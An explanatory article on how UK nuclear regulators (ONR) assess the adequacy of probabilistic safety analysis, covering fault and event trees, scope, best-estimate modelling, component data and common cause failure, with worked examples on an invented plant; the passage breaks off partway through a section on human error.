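# How UK nuclear regulators judge the adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis

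## What a probabilistic safety analysis is and how it reaches the UK regulator

Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) is a method for estimating how often a nuclear plant could suffer accidents of different severity, and which failures contribute most to them. Analysts build a logic model of the plant, add failure rates for equipment and people, and calculate the frequency of these unlikely accidents. Engineers in the United States call it probabilistic risk assessment. In Britain the results go to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent regulator of nuclear safety and security, whose inspectors judge whether an analysis is good enough to support the argument that a plant is safe.

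If a reactor would damage its fuel once in a million years, sixty years of operation will give almost no direct evidence of that frequency. PSA therefore estimates it from events that happen often enough to count, such as grid failures, diesel generators failing to start and operators missing alarms.

### From a single fault to an accident frequency

Each accident in the model begins with an initiating event, which is a fault or hazard that disturbs the plant, such as a burst pipe, a fire, an operator's error or the loss of the electricity grid. An event tree sets out what could happen next. Each branch point represents one safety function, such as the supply of emergency power, and by convention the upper branch means the function succeeds and the lower branch means it fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a function, using AND and OR gates to break it down into the separate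 events that could cause it. These definitions are from ONR's guide for its PSA specialists, *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024). Other organisations may define the terms slightly differently.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on an invented plant, far simpler than any real one. This example plant loses the grid 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. It then relies on two main diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps that cool the fuel, and each of which fails with probability 0.02. Behind them stands a backup set that fails with probability 0.01. If all three fail, the fuel overheats and core damage follows. The event tree has three ends:

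| What happens after the loss of the grid | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least one main diesel works | 0.1 × 0.9996 = 0.09996 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both main diesels fail, the backup set works | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.99 = 3.96 × 10⁻⁵ | Fuel stays cool |
| Both main diesels and the backup set fail | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Core damage |

The figure 0.0004 is 0.02 × 0.02, the probability that both main diesels fail if the failures are independent. On that assumption, the core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about once in 2.5 million years of operation. A fault tree would supply the probabilities at the branch points. The tree for the main diesels has an AND gate at the top, because both must fail, and an OR gate under each diesel, because a diesel can fail to start, stop after an hour or be out for repair when grid power is lost.

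Software then reduces the trees to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident: take away any member and the accident does not happen. With each generator's failure counted as one event, the example plant has a single minimal cut set, made up of the loss of the grid and the failure of all three generators. A real plant has a great many. For each set the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the other failures, and then adds up the products:

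core damage frequency ≈ sum over all minimal cut sets of (initiating event frequency × product of failure probabilities)

The sum is slightly too high because it counts more than once the cases where two sets occur together, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

Cut sets are useful partly because they show dependencies between failures that are missed when probabilities are simply multiplied. If both main diesels drew their fuel from one tank, for example, there would be a second cut set consisting of loss of the grid, bad fuel in the tank and failure of the backup generator. If the chance of bad fuel were above 0.0004, this new cut set would contribute more than the original one. Analysts link the event trees and fault trees into one model so that the calculation includes such dependencies. Simpler studies, which the industry tends to call quantitative risk assessments,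 typically use one kind of tree or the other without linking them.

### Levels 1, 2 and 3

Core damage is not yet harm to anybody. PSA practice therefore divides the road from fault to harm into stages, which ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), a companion guide for inspectors who are not PSA specialists, sets out as follows:

- Level 1 runs from initiating events to fuel damage. It ends in a set of plant damage states, which describe the condition of the plant when the fuel fails. The 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the example plant is a Level 1 result.
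- Level 2 takes up those damage states and models the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in, along with the physical processes of a severe accident. It ends in release categories. Each groups accident sequences with a similar source term, meaning the quantity, make-up and timing of the radioactive material that escapes.
- Level 3 follows the release into the environment and estimates its effects on people and their surroundings.

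The scheme was developed around light water reactors, the most common type, and some other designs have no clear line between Level 1 and Level 2.

ONR expresses its risk levels in terms of radiation doses and deaths, so an analysis that stops at core damage frequency cannot be compared with them. Each measure of risk has two levels. The basic safety level (BSL) is the level that ONR expects a new facility at least to meet. The basic safety objective (BSO) is a lower level of risk, reflecting modern standards, below which inspectors need not seek further improvement.

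### The safety case and the other two analyses

ONR assesses a PSA as part of a safety case, the documented argument and evidence by which an operator shows that its plant is safe. *Safety cases*, ONR's general guide on the subject, sets out how a case should link claims to evidence through arguments. A claim might be that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier in normal operation and in the faults that operators can anticipate. The arguments give the reasoning, and the evidence includes test results, operating experience and analyses such as the PSA. The dutyholder, ONR's term for the organisation responsible for safety, owns the case and is its main user, because the people who run the plant are supposed to work from it.

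For a plant with large hazards, ONR expects the safety case to include two further kinds of fault analysis, design basis analysis (DBA) and severe accident analysis. DBA is the main deterministic argument, in which the analyst makes cautious assumptions throughout and checks that the plant withstands a defined set of faults. Under ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), that set can leave out plant faults rarer than about one in 100,000 years, but each sequence must allow for the worst maintenance outage that the rules permit and for one further failure in the safety equipment. On the example plant, this could mean assuming that one main diesel is out for maintenance and the other fails, then checking that the backup set alone can cool the fuel. DBA gives a yes or no answer and does not estimate accident frequency. In a PSA, the analyst uses best estimates, because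 one deliberately pessimistic number can hide the main contributors to the risk, and considers much rarer initiating events, down to 10⁻⁹ a year where the consequences could be high. In severe accident analysis, the analyst assumes that protection has failed, takes a state such as molten fuel, and works out how to contain and cool it. ONR wants this partly because the DBA or the PSA may be wrong or incomplete, so rarity alone does not justify leaving out a severe accident.

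### How the licence brings PSA in

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation of the kinds defined in law without a licence from ONR, and ONR may attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. There are 36 standard conditions, by the count in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a briefing from a set of barristers. They cover power stations, fuel factories, waste stores and the yards that build and refuel nuclear submarines. Most of the conditions ask the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for something, and ONR's guidance then explains where PSA comes into adequacy. Four conditions do most of the work:

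- Condition 23, on operating rules, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. For complex, high-hazard facilities ONR expects that case to draw on both PSA and deterministic analysis.
- Condition 14, on safety documentation, requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases.
- Condition 15 requires periodic review. ONR would not expect more than ten years between reviews without a robust justification, and the licensee should use each one to update or extend the PSA, or to produce a PSA if the plant has none.
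- Condition 17, on management systems, requires quality assurance for everything that affects safety, which takes in every phase of a PSA and its later use.

Other conditions bring PSA into decisions about modifications, operating instructions and maintenance. ONR looks for a PSA in the safety case of a power reactor, a facility with significant complexity, or a facility whose risks might come near ONR's numerical levels. A simple store where radioactive material sits passively would not normally need one.

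A reactor vendor may submit a PSA long before any site or licence exists, through generic design assessment (GDA), in which ONR examines the design in stages. No licence condition binds the vendor at that point, but ONR applies the same broad principles.

ONR also holds copies of the PSA models for all civil reactors operating or under construction in the UK, and its PSA team runs them after incidents. In one anonymised case, repeated grid supply failures led to unplanned shutdowns and damaged some equipment at a facility. The facility's PSA included a loss-of-grid fault, but at the normal frequency for that type of plant. ONR's analysts raised the frequency to match what had happened, found that the increase in risk was of high safety significance, and passed the result to the inspectors dealing with the dutyholder.

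The scale behind that phrase can be applied to the example plant. Once the grid has failed, the chance of core damage is 0.0004 × 0.01, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. ONR classes an event with a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as minor. If one main diesel had been out for repair that day, the chance would have been 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in the highest class, for probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The grid failure is the same in both cases, so an incident report covering only that failure would omit most of the difference between them.

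### What binds the operator and what guides the inspector

Acts of Parliament, regulations and licence conditions bind the dutyholder. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes the broadest duty, requiring employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR also writes two layers of guidance for its own staff, which rank below the law.

The Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) give inspectors a common framework for judging safety cases. ONR and its predecessors have issued them since 1979, and the current edition dates from 2014, after a review that followed the Fukushima accident. Most of the principles are guidance, but some passages refer to legal requirements, which are binding. The technical assessment guides (TAGs) explain how to apply the principles in a particular field. TAG 030 covers the adequacy of PSA modelling and TAG 116 the use of PSA; both current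 issues date from September 2024. TAG 001 on safety cases replaced TAG 050 and TAG 051 in June 2026, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced. TAG 030 still cites one of the replaced guides.

ONR states that dutyholders should not read TAG 030 as "a prescriptive set of legal requirements". They may use other methods if the outcome is equally valid, and inspectors should then judge the work on its merits. An inspector therefore cannot reject a PSA simply for departing from the guide. To reject one, the inspector must find that the safety case is inadequate or that the dutyholder has not shown that it meets its legal duties. The guidance still matters in practice because a dutyholder who uses another method has to persuade ONR that it achieves the same standard of safety.

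### The five principles, old and new

Five principles in the 2014 SAPs deal directly with PSA. ONR is replacing that edition, and its draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), renumbers the principles.

| Subject | 2014 edition | 2026 draft | What the dutyholder should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | FA.10 | PSA.1 | A suitable and sufficient PSA, as part of both the fault analysis and the design work |
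| Validity | FA.11 | PSA.2 | A model that matches the present design and operation |
| Scope and extent | FA.12 | PSA.3 | Coverage of all significant radioactive sources, permitted operating states and relevant initiating faults |
| Adequate representation | FA.13 | PSA.4 | A model that represents the facility or site adequately |
| Use | FA.14 | PSA.5 | Use of the PSA in design and in safe operation |

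The five principles are worded identically in the two editions, but the explanatory text beneath them has changed. In 2014 ONR wanted designers to avoid any class of accident or feature that contributed disproportionately to the risk, of the order of a tenth or more. The draft is less strict on this point, allowing such a contributor if the dutyholder identifies, understands and justifies it. It is stricter on Level 3 PSA, explicitly calling for one where an accident could have consequences for society at large, which the 2014 text on the need for PSA does not.

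In the consultation document, ONR (2026) also proposes to call its numerical targets "risk indicators" and to replace the BSO with a regulatory focus level (RFL). The new name is meant to make clear that ONR uses the lower figure to decide where to focus its attention, not as a goal for the dutyholder.

ONR consulted on the draft from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) schedules the final version for December 2026. As of 5 December it had not appeared, so the 2014 edition still applies. The numerical part of the draft is the least settled, because ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the findings of a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk. TAG 030 and TAG 116 both use the FA numbers and are not due for review until September 2027. Unless ONR brings those reviews forward,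 inspectors may spend some months using guides whose numbering does not match the new principles.

### How PSA came into British reactors

The first British nuclear power stations to have PSA models were the advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British type with carbon dioxide as coolant and graphite in the core. The designers of the first five (Dungeness B, Hinkley Point B, Hunterston B, Hartlepool and Heysham 1) worked from a deterministic safety case, and analysts built the PSA models only after the stations had begun to operate. According to ONR, parts of those models remain closely tied to the deterministic case, especially for hazards. This limits how far they can provide an independent view of the plant.

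Heysham 2 and Torness were the last two advanced gas-cooled reactor stations. Their designers had a PSA of the reactor at power during design and construction, and it led them to separate safety equipment more thoroughly. Both stations also acquired a risk monitor, a version of the model that staff use to see how risk changes with the state of the plant. The monitors' coverage is still partial because none of the PSAs for the advanced gas-cooled reactors models operation during shutdown.

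Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor and the last nuclear station to enter service in the UK, has a full-scope PSA that includes shutdown states and hazards. Its staff use the model to plan maintenance and outages, assess modifications and decide how long equipment may stay out of service. Designs that have since completed GDA have similarly broad models, which cover fuel storage and handling as well as the reactor. The developers of Hinkley Point C, which is under construction, replaced the PSA from the design assessment with a new one. They used a semi-automated tool to build its detailed fault trees from the piping and instrumentation diagrams. They have since added detailed models of internal fire, internal flooding and earthquakes, as well as an updated Level 2 analysis and a Level 3 analysis.

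## What the analysis must cover

ONR expects a PSA for power reactors, other complex facilities and facilities whose risks may challenge its numerical levels. The 2026 draft keeps all three cases. Principle FA.12 (PSA.3 in the draft) defines the scope by radioactive sources, operating states and initiating faults.

### Which facilities need a PSA

Reactors warrant a PSA because they are complex and an accident could do great harm. ONR adds in TAG 116 that PSA is often the only technique that can identify how initiating events, hazards, equipment, operators' actions and support systems depend on one another. The same reasoning applies to a complicated fuel factory or waste plant. The inspector considers whether the usual design basis techniques capture those dependencies at such a site and, if this is in doubt, asks for a PSA or a simpler quantitative risk assessment.

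In the third case, a dutyholder needs some idea of the risk before it can know whether it needs a PSA. A rough calculation on cautious assumptions is often enough. If a building holds so little radioactive material that even a pessimistic estimate of the risk falls well below ONR's levels, a PSA would be disproportionate. The dutyholder may still build one for its own purposes, but inspectors should not focus on it.

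Some legacy waste stores are too poorly understood for a PSA. When a store's contents are unknown, nobody can say with much confidence how a fault would develop, and the probabilities on the branches of an event tree would be guesses. ONR suggests that the dutyholder might instead produce a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible conditions, or a screening analysis, which identifies the uncertainties that further research could reduce. A simple quantitative assessment, repeated with different assumptions, can still identify the features that matter most to the risk, and even a fault tree without numbers can expose a vulnerability. The dutyholder must provide an adequate design basis analysis in any case. A poorly understood store can also be very hazardous, and the ONR draft allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself where knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

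### Sources and operating states

The sources of radioactivity on a reactor site include the core, the ponds where spent fuel cools, the machinery that moves fuel (the fuel route) and the waste tanks. The core generally carries the highest risk, but in TAG 030 ONR looks for analysts to give the quantity, form and location of all the radioactive material in the facility, and to justify leaving out any source.

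The analysis must also cover accidents that release radioactive material without damaging the core. In a pressurised water reactor, a ruptured steam generator tube can let radioactive coolant escape from the reactor circuit while the fuel stays intact. The release would be small, but such accidents are more frequent than core damage, and the dutyholder has to study them separately to show the risk of low doses to the public.

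The operating states include full power, low power, start-up, shutdown, and refuelling and maintenance outages. Analysts typically model full power first and extend the model to the other states later, if at all. A reactor still poses a risk after it is shut down, because the fuel keeps producing heat and staff take safety equipment apart during outages.

New states can also appear late in a plant's life. ONR describes an unnamed facility that changed how it operated as it approached closure, which put extra demands on its fuel handling cranes. The dutyholder had to adapt its PSA to the new mode, and the adapted model showed that some of the cranes presented a relatively high risk. The dutyholder then modified the cranes, which the old model would have given it no reason to do.

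### Faults, hazards and their combinations

The third item in FA.12 covers equipment failures and human errors, internal hazards such as fires, burst pipes and dropped loads, and external hazards such as earthquakes and extreme weather. Analysts can search for initiating events by working back from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes, as in a master logic diagram, or by working forward from the failure of each component, as in a failure modes and effects analysis. ONR expects analysts to record their methods in detail, search experience at similar plants, and include partial as well as total failures in their list of initiating events.

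PSA usually excludes malicious acts. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, covers full power, low power and shutdown but leaves out sabotage and deliberate aircraft crashes. ONR assesses security threats under separate legislation, and researchers are still studying the use of PSA for them.

Adding a hazard means extending the existing trees as well as putting a new event at the front of them. TAG 030 gives the example of a valve that is normally closed, needs to stay closed, and would stay closed if it lost power. A model of internal faults does not need to include the valve's power supply. But a fire could damage cables in a way that energises the valve and opens it, so the fire analyst has to trace power supplies that the original analyst did not need to include.

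Hazards can also occur together. Some are correlated, as high winds are with storm surges, and some are consequences of others, as when an earthquake starts a fire. Others coincide by chance, which is more likely when one of them, such as a flood or a heatwave, lasts for days. Suppose a site has strong earthquakes with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and serious fires with a frequency of 0.01 a year. If the two were independent, the frequency of both on the same day would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If one such earthquake in ten starts a serious fire, the frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, more than 3,000 times higher. The ONR draft warns analysts who screen out combinations that the first hazard may make the second more likely than its normal frequency suggests.

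Many sites have more than one reactor, and an earthquake or a grid failure can affect them all. A release at one unit could also hinder staff at neighbouring units. British operators, however, have built their models around a single representative unit. The models for the advanced gas-cooled reactors still identify faults that affect several units and represent the shared feed water supplies and cross-connections between units. Hinkley Point C has a single-unit PSA and a separate scoping analysis of whole-site risk.

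ONR is pragmatic about whether a site needs a full multi-unit model. Such a model takes a great deal of work and magnifies uncertainties that are already large for one unit, such as how likely similar components are to fail together, so it may not be worthwhile for a site with few years left to run. Consequences are easier to estimate. ONR's research found that adding up the results for single units gives a good approximation when the releases are simultaneous, though releases at different times have more complex effects.

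### How rare an event can be and still count

For events with high consequences, the PSA threshold of 10⁻⁹ a year is 10,000 times lower than the design basis cut-off of about 10⁻⁵. The design basis cut-off is higher because each fault in the design basis is subject to demanding rules, and ONR limits the analysis to a defined range of frequencies so that these rules do not become unduly onerous. Including a rare event in a PSA takes modelling effort but imposes no such rules, and the event adds to the total only in proportion to its frequency. Under TAG 116, inspectors therefore check that the analyst has not applied the design basis cut-off to the PSA.

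Analysts describe natural hazards with a hazard curve, which plots the severity of a flood, wind or earthquake against how often that severity is exceeded. Designers choose one severity from the curve, traditionally the one exceeded once in 10,000 years, and make the plant withstand it with a margin. Most of the remaining risk comes from worse events. In *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles*, Thompson, Allmark and colleagues (2015), all ONR inspectors, therefore expect failures beyond the design basis to dominate the risk from natural hazards. They add that they had not seen licensees fully explore this in their safety cases.

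Under the explanatory text of the draft PSA.3, an analyst need include rare faults only if the results might affect the plant's design or operation, and must justify the criteria for excluding the rest. The draft contains no figure of 10⁻⁹. This approach fits the purpose of the analysis better than a fixed number, and nobody can measure a frequency of once in a billion years. But it leaves more to judgement, because the analyst must estimate what a fault would contribute before deciding whether to analyse it.

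Whatever the threshold, the small contributions that analysts discard can add up. A thousand scenarios that each led to core damage 10⁻⁹ times a year would together contribute 10⁻⁶ a year, more than twice the core damage frequency of the example plant. For fires, analysts divide the plant into compartments and discard the unimportant ones. ONR looks for evidence that the total contribution of the discarded compartments is acceptably small, and expects the results to include an estimate of it.

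### What a gap does to the results

Leaving something out of a PSA makes the total risk estimate too low. It also changes which parts of the plant look important, and ONR warns in both guides that insights from an incomplete PSA will be skewed towards what the analyst has modelled.

Suppose the example plant is shut down for a tenth of each year, during which its fuel still needs pumped cooling and one main diesel is always out for overhaul. Suppose also that an extreme flood, too rare for the design basis at 10⁻⁶ a year, would cut the grid connection and disable all three generators.

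| Route to core damage | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails at power | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0004 × 0.01 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Grid fails during shutdown | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Extreme flood | 10⁻⁶ × 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 3.36 × 10⁻⁶ |

A model limited to grid failures at power would include only about 11% of this total. An operator relying on it might buy a better backup generator, because halving that generator's failure probability would halve the modelled risk, but the true total would fall by about a third. Hiring a spare diesel for each outage would cut the true total by more than half if the spare were as reliable as the diesel under overhaul, but the model would show no benefit.

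Several of the common limitations that ONR lists in TAG 116 are gaps of this kind:

- The model covers only operation at power and omits shutdown, as with the advanced gas-cooled reactors.
- It leaves out some sources of radioactivity, such as the fuel route.
- It concentrates on internal faults and gives little attention to hazards.
- It drops faults that develop slowly, for example those that leave operators more than 24 hours to respond.
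- It assumes that all equipment is available and ignores routine maintenance.
- It pays little attention to errors that cause faults or lie hidden, such as a valve that staff leave in the wrong position after maintenance and that nobody notices until the system has to work.

Other entries on the list also distort the results. Most models leave out repairs because nobody knows how long they would take after a fault, and this omission makes the estimated risk too high. Some analysts assume that every fault of one type happens in the same part of the plant, for example that all boiler tube leaks occur in one quadrant. The total risk may then be about right, while the equipment in that quadrant looks more important than identical equipment elsewhere. Uneven caution has a similar effect. If the earthquake analysis is more pessimistic than the analysis of internal faults, earthquakes will make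 up a larger share of the estimated risk than they should.

ONR allows some operators to leave gaps in their PSA. It looks for a full-scope PSA from complex new plants, with more detail as a project moves from design assessment to operation. The owner of an older plant may argue that the extra analysis would take more effort than it is worth, and the inspector must decide whether that argument is based on the plant's actual hazard and complexity. Even a tolerable gap can make the PSA unsuitable for a particular use. If an operator wants to modify a system that the PSA does not cover, ONR expects the operator to extend the model or, if there is no time, to assess the effect on risk qualitatively or with a simpler calculation.

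### Fukushima as a lesson in scope

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 illustrates several of these gaps. An earthquake cut off the grid supply, the resulting tsunami flooded emergency generators, and the cores of three reactors melted. A PSA limited to internal faults at a single unit over 24 hours would have included nothing like it, because the accident involved a combination of hazards beyond the design basis, affected several units at once and lasted for days.

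ONR's final report on the accident, published later that year, called for adequate Level 2 PSA, which covers the containment and the release. Under TAG 030, ONR now looks for a PSA to at least Level 2 wherever the off-site consequences could be significant, as at any operating power reactor. The PSA should include all external events that could realistically cause a significant release, even those beyond the design basis.

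The 2011 report also concluded that the accident had revealed no gaps in the scope or depth of the SAPs. The regulator was judging its own rules, and it did change them in the 2014 edition. Thompson and colleagues record a new principle on hazard screening, which ONR had previously covered only by implication, another on analysis beyond the design basis, and much more explanatory text on external flooding. The 2011 conclusion is still plausible, within limits, because the principles already called for a broad analysis. The inspectors' complaint about hazard curves, made four years after the accident, suggests that the weakness lay at least partly in how licensees applied the principles.

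### Whether anyone can show that the list is complete

An obvious objection to FA.12 is that nobody can prove that a list of initiating events (IEs) is complete. Analysts can check it against other lists, past incidents and the results of systematic searches, but these contain only what somebody has already thought of or seen. The difficulty is greater for novel reactors, which have little operating experience. Experts at a symposium that ONR hosted in 2022 expected identifying initiating events for such designs to take more effort than usual. Under TAG 030, inspectors nonetheless consider whether the dutyholder has shown its process to be comprehensive, "so that all possible IEs are identified", which no dutyholder could show if the wording were read literally.

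In practice ONR asks for something more achievable. The dutyholder should state the limits of the PSA, justify them, and explain why the missing parts would not change the conclusions. Where possible it should also judge how large the excluded risks are compared with those it has calculated. For a known gap such as shutdown, a rough calculation like the one for the example plant can be enough to show whether the omission matters. Under the draft PSA.5, anyone using a PSA that is not full scope should take account of what the missing parts might contribute.

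Neither a statement of the PSA's limits nor an uncertainty range calculated from the model's inputs can cover a fault that nobody has imagined. This is one reason ONR treats PSA as only one view of risk, alongside deterministic analysis and good engineering practice. The protection is partial, because analysts use the same exercise to identify faults for the design basis and the PSA, so an event missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Severe accident analysis is less affected because it starts with a damaged plant, whatever caused the damage.

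## How closely the model must match the plant

A fault on the list of initiating events affects the results only through the model of how the plant would respond to it. Two of the five PSA principles govern that model: FA.13 (PSA.4 in the draft), on adequate representation, and FA.11 (PSA.2), on matching the present design and operation. In TAG 030, ONR breaks these into long checklists, and inspectors choose which items to examine. PSAs are so large and complex that an inspector may find shortfalls in any of them, and must then judge how much each shortfall matters to the results.

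### Why ONR asks for best estimates

ONR wants best estimates, with no deliberate bias towards caution or optimism, both in the failure data and in the physical calculations behind the model. The main reason, that uneven caution can hide the largest contributors, is easy to see in numbers. Suppose the example plant had a second route to core damage, a burst pipe, with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, and that the backup generator made no difference to it. If the analyst multiplied that frequency by ten to be safe, the results would change as follows:

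| | Best estimate | Pipe burst overstated tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk from grid failure | 80% | 29% |
| Share of risk from the burst pipe | 20% | 71% |
| Reduction from halving the backup generator's failure probability | 40% | 14% |
| Reduction from halving the frequency of pipe bursts | 10% | 36% |

Based on the cautious figures, an owner with money for one improvement would improve the pipe, although improving the generator would cut the risk four times as much. Applying the same caution everywhere would still distort the comparison. If an analyst doubled every input, the result would be 16 times too high for a cut set with four members but only four times too high for one with two.

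The safety margin that engineers normally want comes from the design basis analysis. ONR still accepts cautious analysis in a PSA where it is enough to show that a risk is low, or as a first pass to identify what needs closer study. Some conservatism may also be necessary where the data are very uncertain, to avoid unjustified optimism. Under the previous version of TAG 030, ONR's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2019), analysts who had no credible best estimate were to use "reasonably conservative assumptions", whereas the current version asks only for reasonable assumptions. Both versions also require analysts to find out how much the results depend on those assumptions.

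### Grouping faults and defining success

A reactor has too many possible faults for each to have its own event tree, so analysts put similar ones into groups. Inspectors check that the frequency of each group is the sum of its members' frequencies and that the most severe member represents the rest. This usually overstates the risk. If nine out of ten grid failures at the example plant ended before the fuel could overheat, treating every failure as a long one would overstate the core damage frequency tenfold.

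A group can also be too broad. ONR's example is a group defined only as disturbances that cause the reactor to shut down, which would hide the particular fault behind a weakness. A group may also have no single member that is worst in every respect. A large pipe break drains the reactor circuit quickly, but it also lowers the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to refill the circuit, which a small break may not do. ONR described this kind of grouping as always conservative in 2019, but as "often" conservative in 2024.

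The analyst then sets success criteria for each group, specifying which equipment has to work, for how long, and how late an operator can still act. These depend on calculations of temperature, pressure and coolant level, which ONR expects to be realistic and specific to the facility. Using cautious calculations from the design basis analysis can change the result greatly. At the example plant, one main diesel is enough to cool the fuel. If a pessimistic calculation led the analyst to require both, the calculated probability of failure would rise from 0.0004 to 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396, and the core damage frequency from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

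Choosing too short a mission time, the period for which equipment has to keep running, is a common error that makes the plant look safer than it is. A diesel that breaks down 0.0005 times per running hour has a 1.2% chance of stopping within 24 hours and a 3.5% chance within 72. Many analysts have used 24 or 48 hours. ONR looks for evidence that by the end of the mission time the plant has reached a safe state that it can hold without starting any further systems. If it has not, the model should count the sequence as core damage.

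Inspectors may repeat a sample of the supporting calculations and compare the answers. They also look for evidence that the computer codes are valid for the way the analysts used them. In the draft SAPs, ONR prefers validation against experience or experiment. Where neither is possible, the draft allows comparison with other models, which is a weaker check because two models can share a mistake.

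### Fault trees and lopsided models

A system fault tree must be detailed enough to show what each system depends on, including power supplies, control signals and cooling. The example plant's main diesels could both overheat if a single ventilation system served their rooms, even if they had separate fuel tanks. Analysts sometimes group many parts into one "super-component" to keep the tree manageable. If they include the same ventilation system in two super-components instead of modelling it separately, the software treats the two as independent and underestimates the risk. ONR therefore expects analysts to list what each super-component contains and what it depends on outside its boundary.

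Some dependencies are circular. A diesel generator may need cooling water from a pump that runs on the generator's power, and fault tree software cannot handle this loop until the analyst cuts it. Inspectors look for an explanation of each cut, because a careless cut can remove a real dependency. They also check that the fault trees account for equipment out of service for testing or maintenance, in every configuration the plant's procedures permit.

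Models can also be lopsided, as when analysts put all boiler leaks in one quadrant to save building several event trees. Suppose serious fires start in the example plant's two main diesel rooms 0.01 times a year in total, equally often in each, and that a fire destroys the diesel in that room and cuts the grid supply. An analyst who puts every fire in room A still gets the right total, 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The error appears when staff use the model to plan maintenance:

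| State of the plant | Annual rate of core damage from fire, both rooms modelled | Same, all fires placed in room A |
|---|---|---|
| Both main diesels available | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Diesel A out for repair | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Diesel B out for repair | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lopsided model shows no increase in fire risk when diesel A is out of service, although the real risk rises by a factor of about 25. ONR considers avoiding artificial asymmetry extremely important in a PSA that feeds a risk monitor or ranks equipment by importance. The model should still include real asymmetries, such as a pump that normally runs while its twin stands by.

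### Component data

ONR ranks failure data from the site first, followed by data from the same fleet of stations, generic data from the nuclear industry, generic data from other industries such as oil and gas, and finally the manufacturer's figures. One site seldom has enough failures to give a reliable rate, so good practice is to combine its records with wider data by a method such as Bayesian updating, which weights each source by the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose the example plant's figure of 0.02 came from generic data equivalent to two failures in 100 starts, and its own diesels then failed three times in 50 starts. The updated estimate would be 5 ÷ 150, or 0.033, and the chance of two independent failures would nearly triple.

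The data also have to cover the same failures as the event in the model. If the generic records for diesels include failures of the starting batteries, a fault tree with a separate battery event counts those failures twice. If the records exclude them and the tree has no such event, the analysis leaves them out. ONR does not regard a failure probability based only on a system's safety class as a best estimate. The class mainly reflects how important the system is, not how it has performed.

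The failure probability of standby equipment depends on how often staff test it. A fault that arises between tests goes undetected for half the interval on average. A generator that develops such a fault 0.24 times a year would be unavailable 1% of the time with monthly tests (0.24 × 1/12 × 1/2) and 3% of the time with quarterly tests. Inspectors therefore look for a reference to the relevant test schedule.

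### Common cause failure

The core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year assumes that the two main diesels fail independently. In practice one design error or one maintenance mistake can disable both. Analysts put the shared causes that they can identify, such as a common ventilation system, directly into the fault trees. For the rest they use a statistical model of common cause failure, of which the simplest is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that also disables its partner. If each component fails with probability q, then:

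probability that both fail = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

The first term is the chance of two separate failures and the second is the chance of a shared one. With q = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the result is 0.019² + 0.001, or 1.36 × 10⁻³. Replacing the earlier 0.0004 with this value raises the core damage frequency to 0.1 × 1.36 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Shared causes account for almost three-quarters of the risk, although only one diesel failure in 20 has a shared cause.

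Leaving out common cause failure also makes extra copies of the same equipment look far more useful than they are. If the owner added a third identical diesel, a model with independent failures would show the risk falling by a factor of 50. With the beta factor, and assuming that a shared cause would disable all three, the probability that every diesel fails is 0.019³ + 0.001, and the risk falls by only 26%. ONR states in its draft principles that the possibility of common cause failure limits reliability, however many duplicate trains there are. Claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diverse equipment and physical separation.

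The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more, because a shared cause may disable only some members. The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models have extra parameters for such cases. Inspectors check that the chosen model can represent every level of redundancy in the plant, and that it covers failures shared between systems as well as within them. For instance, the example plant's backup set might contain the same type of starter as the main diesels.

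Common cause failures are rare, so analysts take their parameters largely from international databases and judge whether the recorded events could happen at their own plant, given its layout and other defences. That leaves considerable room for judgement. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 would raise the example plant's core damage frequency from 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Until 2024 ONR told inspectors to apply extra scrutiny to any common cause probability below 10⁻⁵ in a PSA. ONR now attaches that threshold to the deterministic design principles and expects the PSA to contain best estimates.

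### Human error

People can disable equipment, start a fault or fail to deal with one. In ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a separate guide for inspectors, these correspond to three types of human action, which enter the model in different places:

- Type A actions come before the fault. A mistake such as leaving a diesel's fuel valve closed after servicing appears as an event in the system fault tree. The analyst must also consider whether a fitter might do the same to both diesels.
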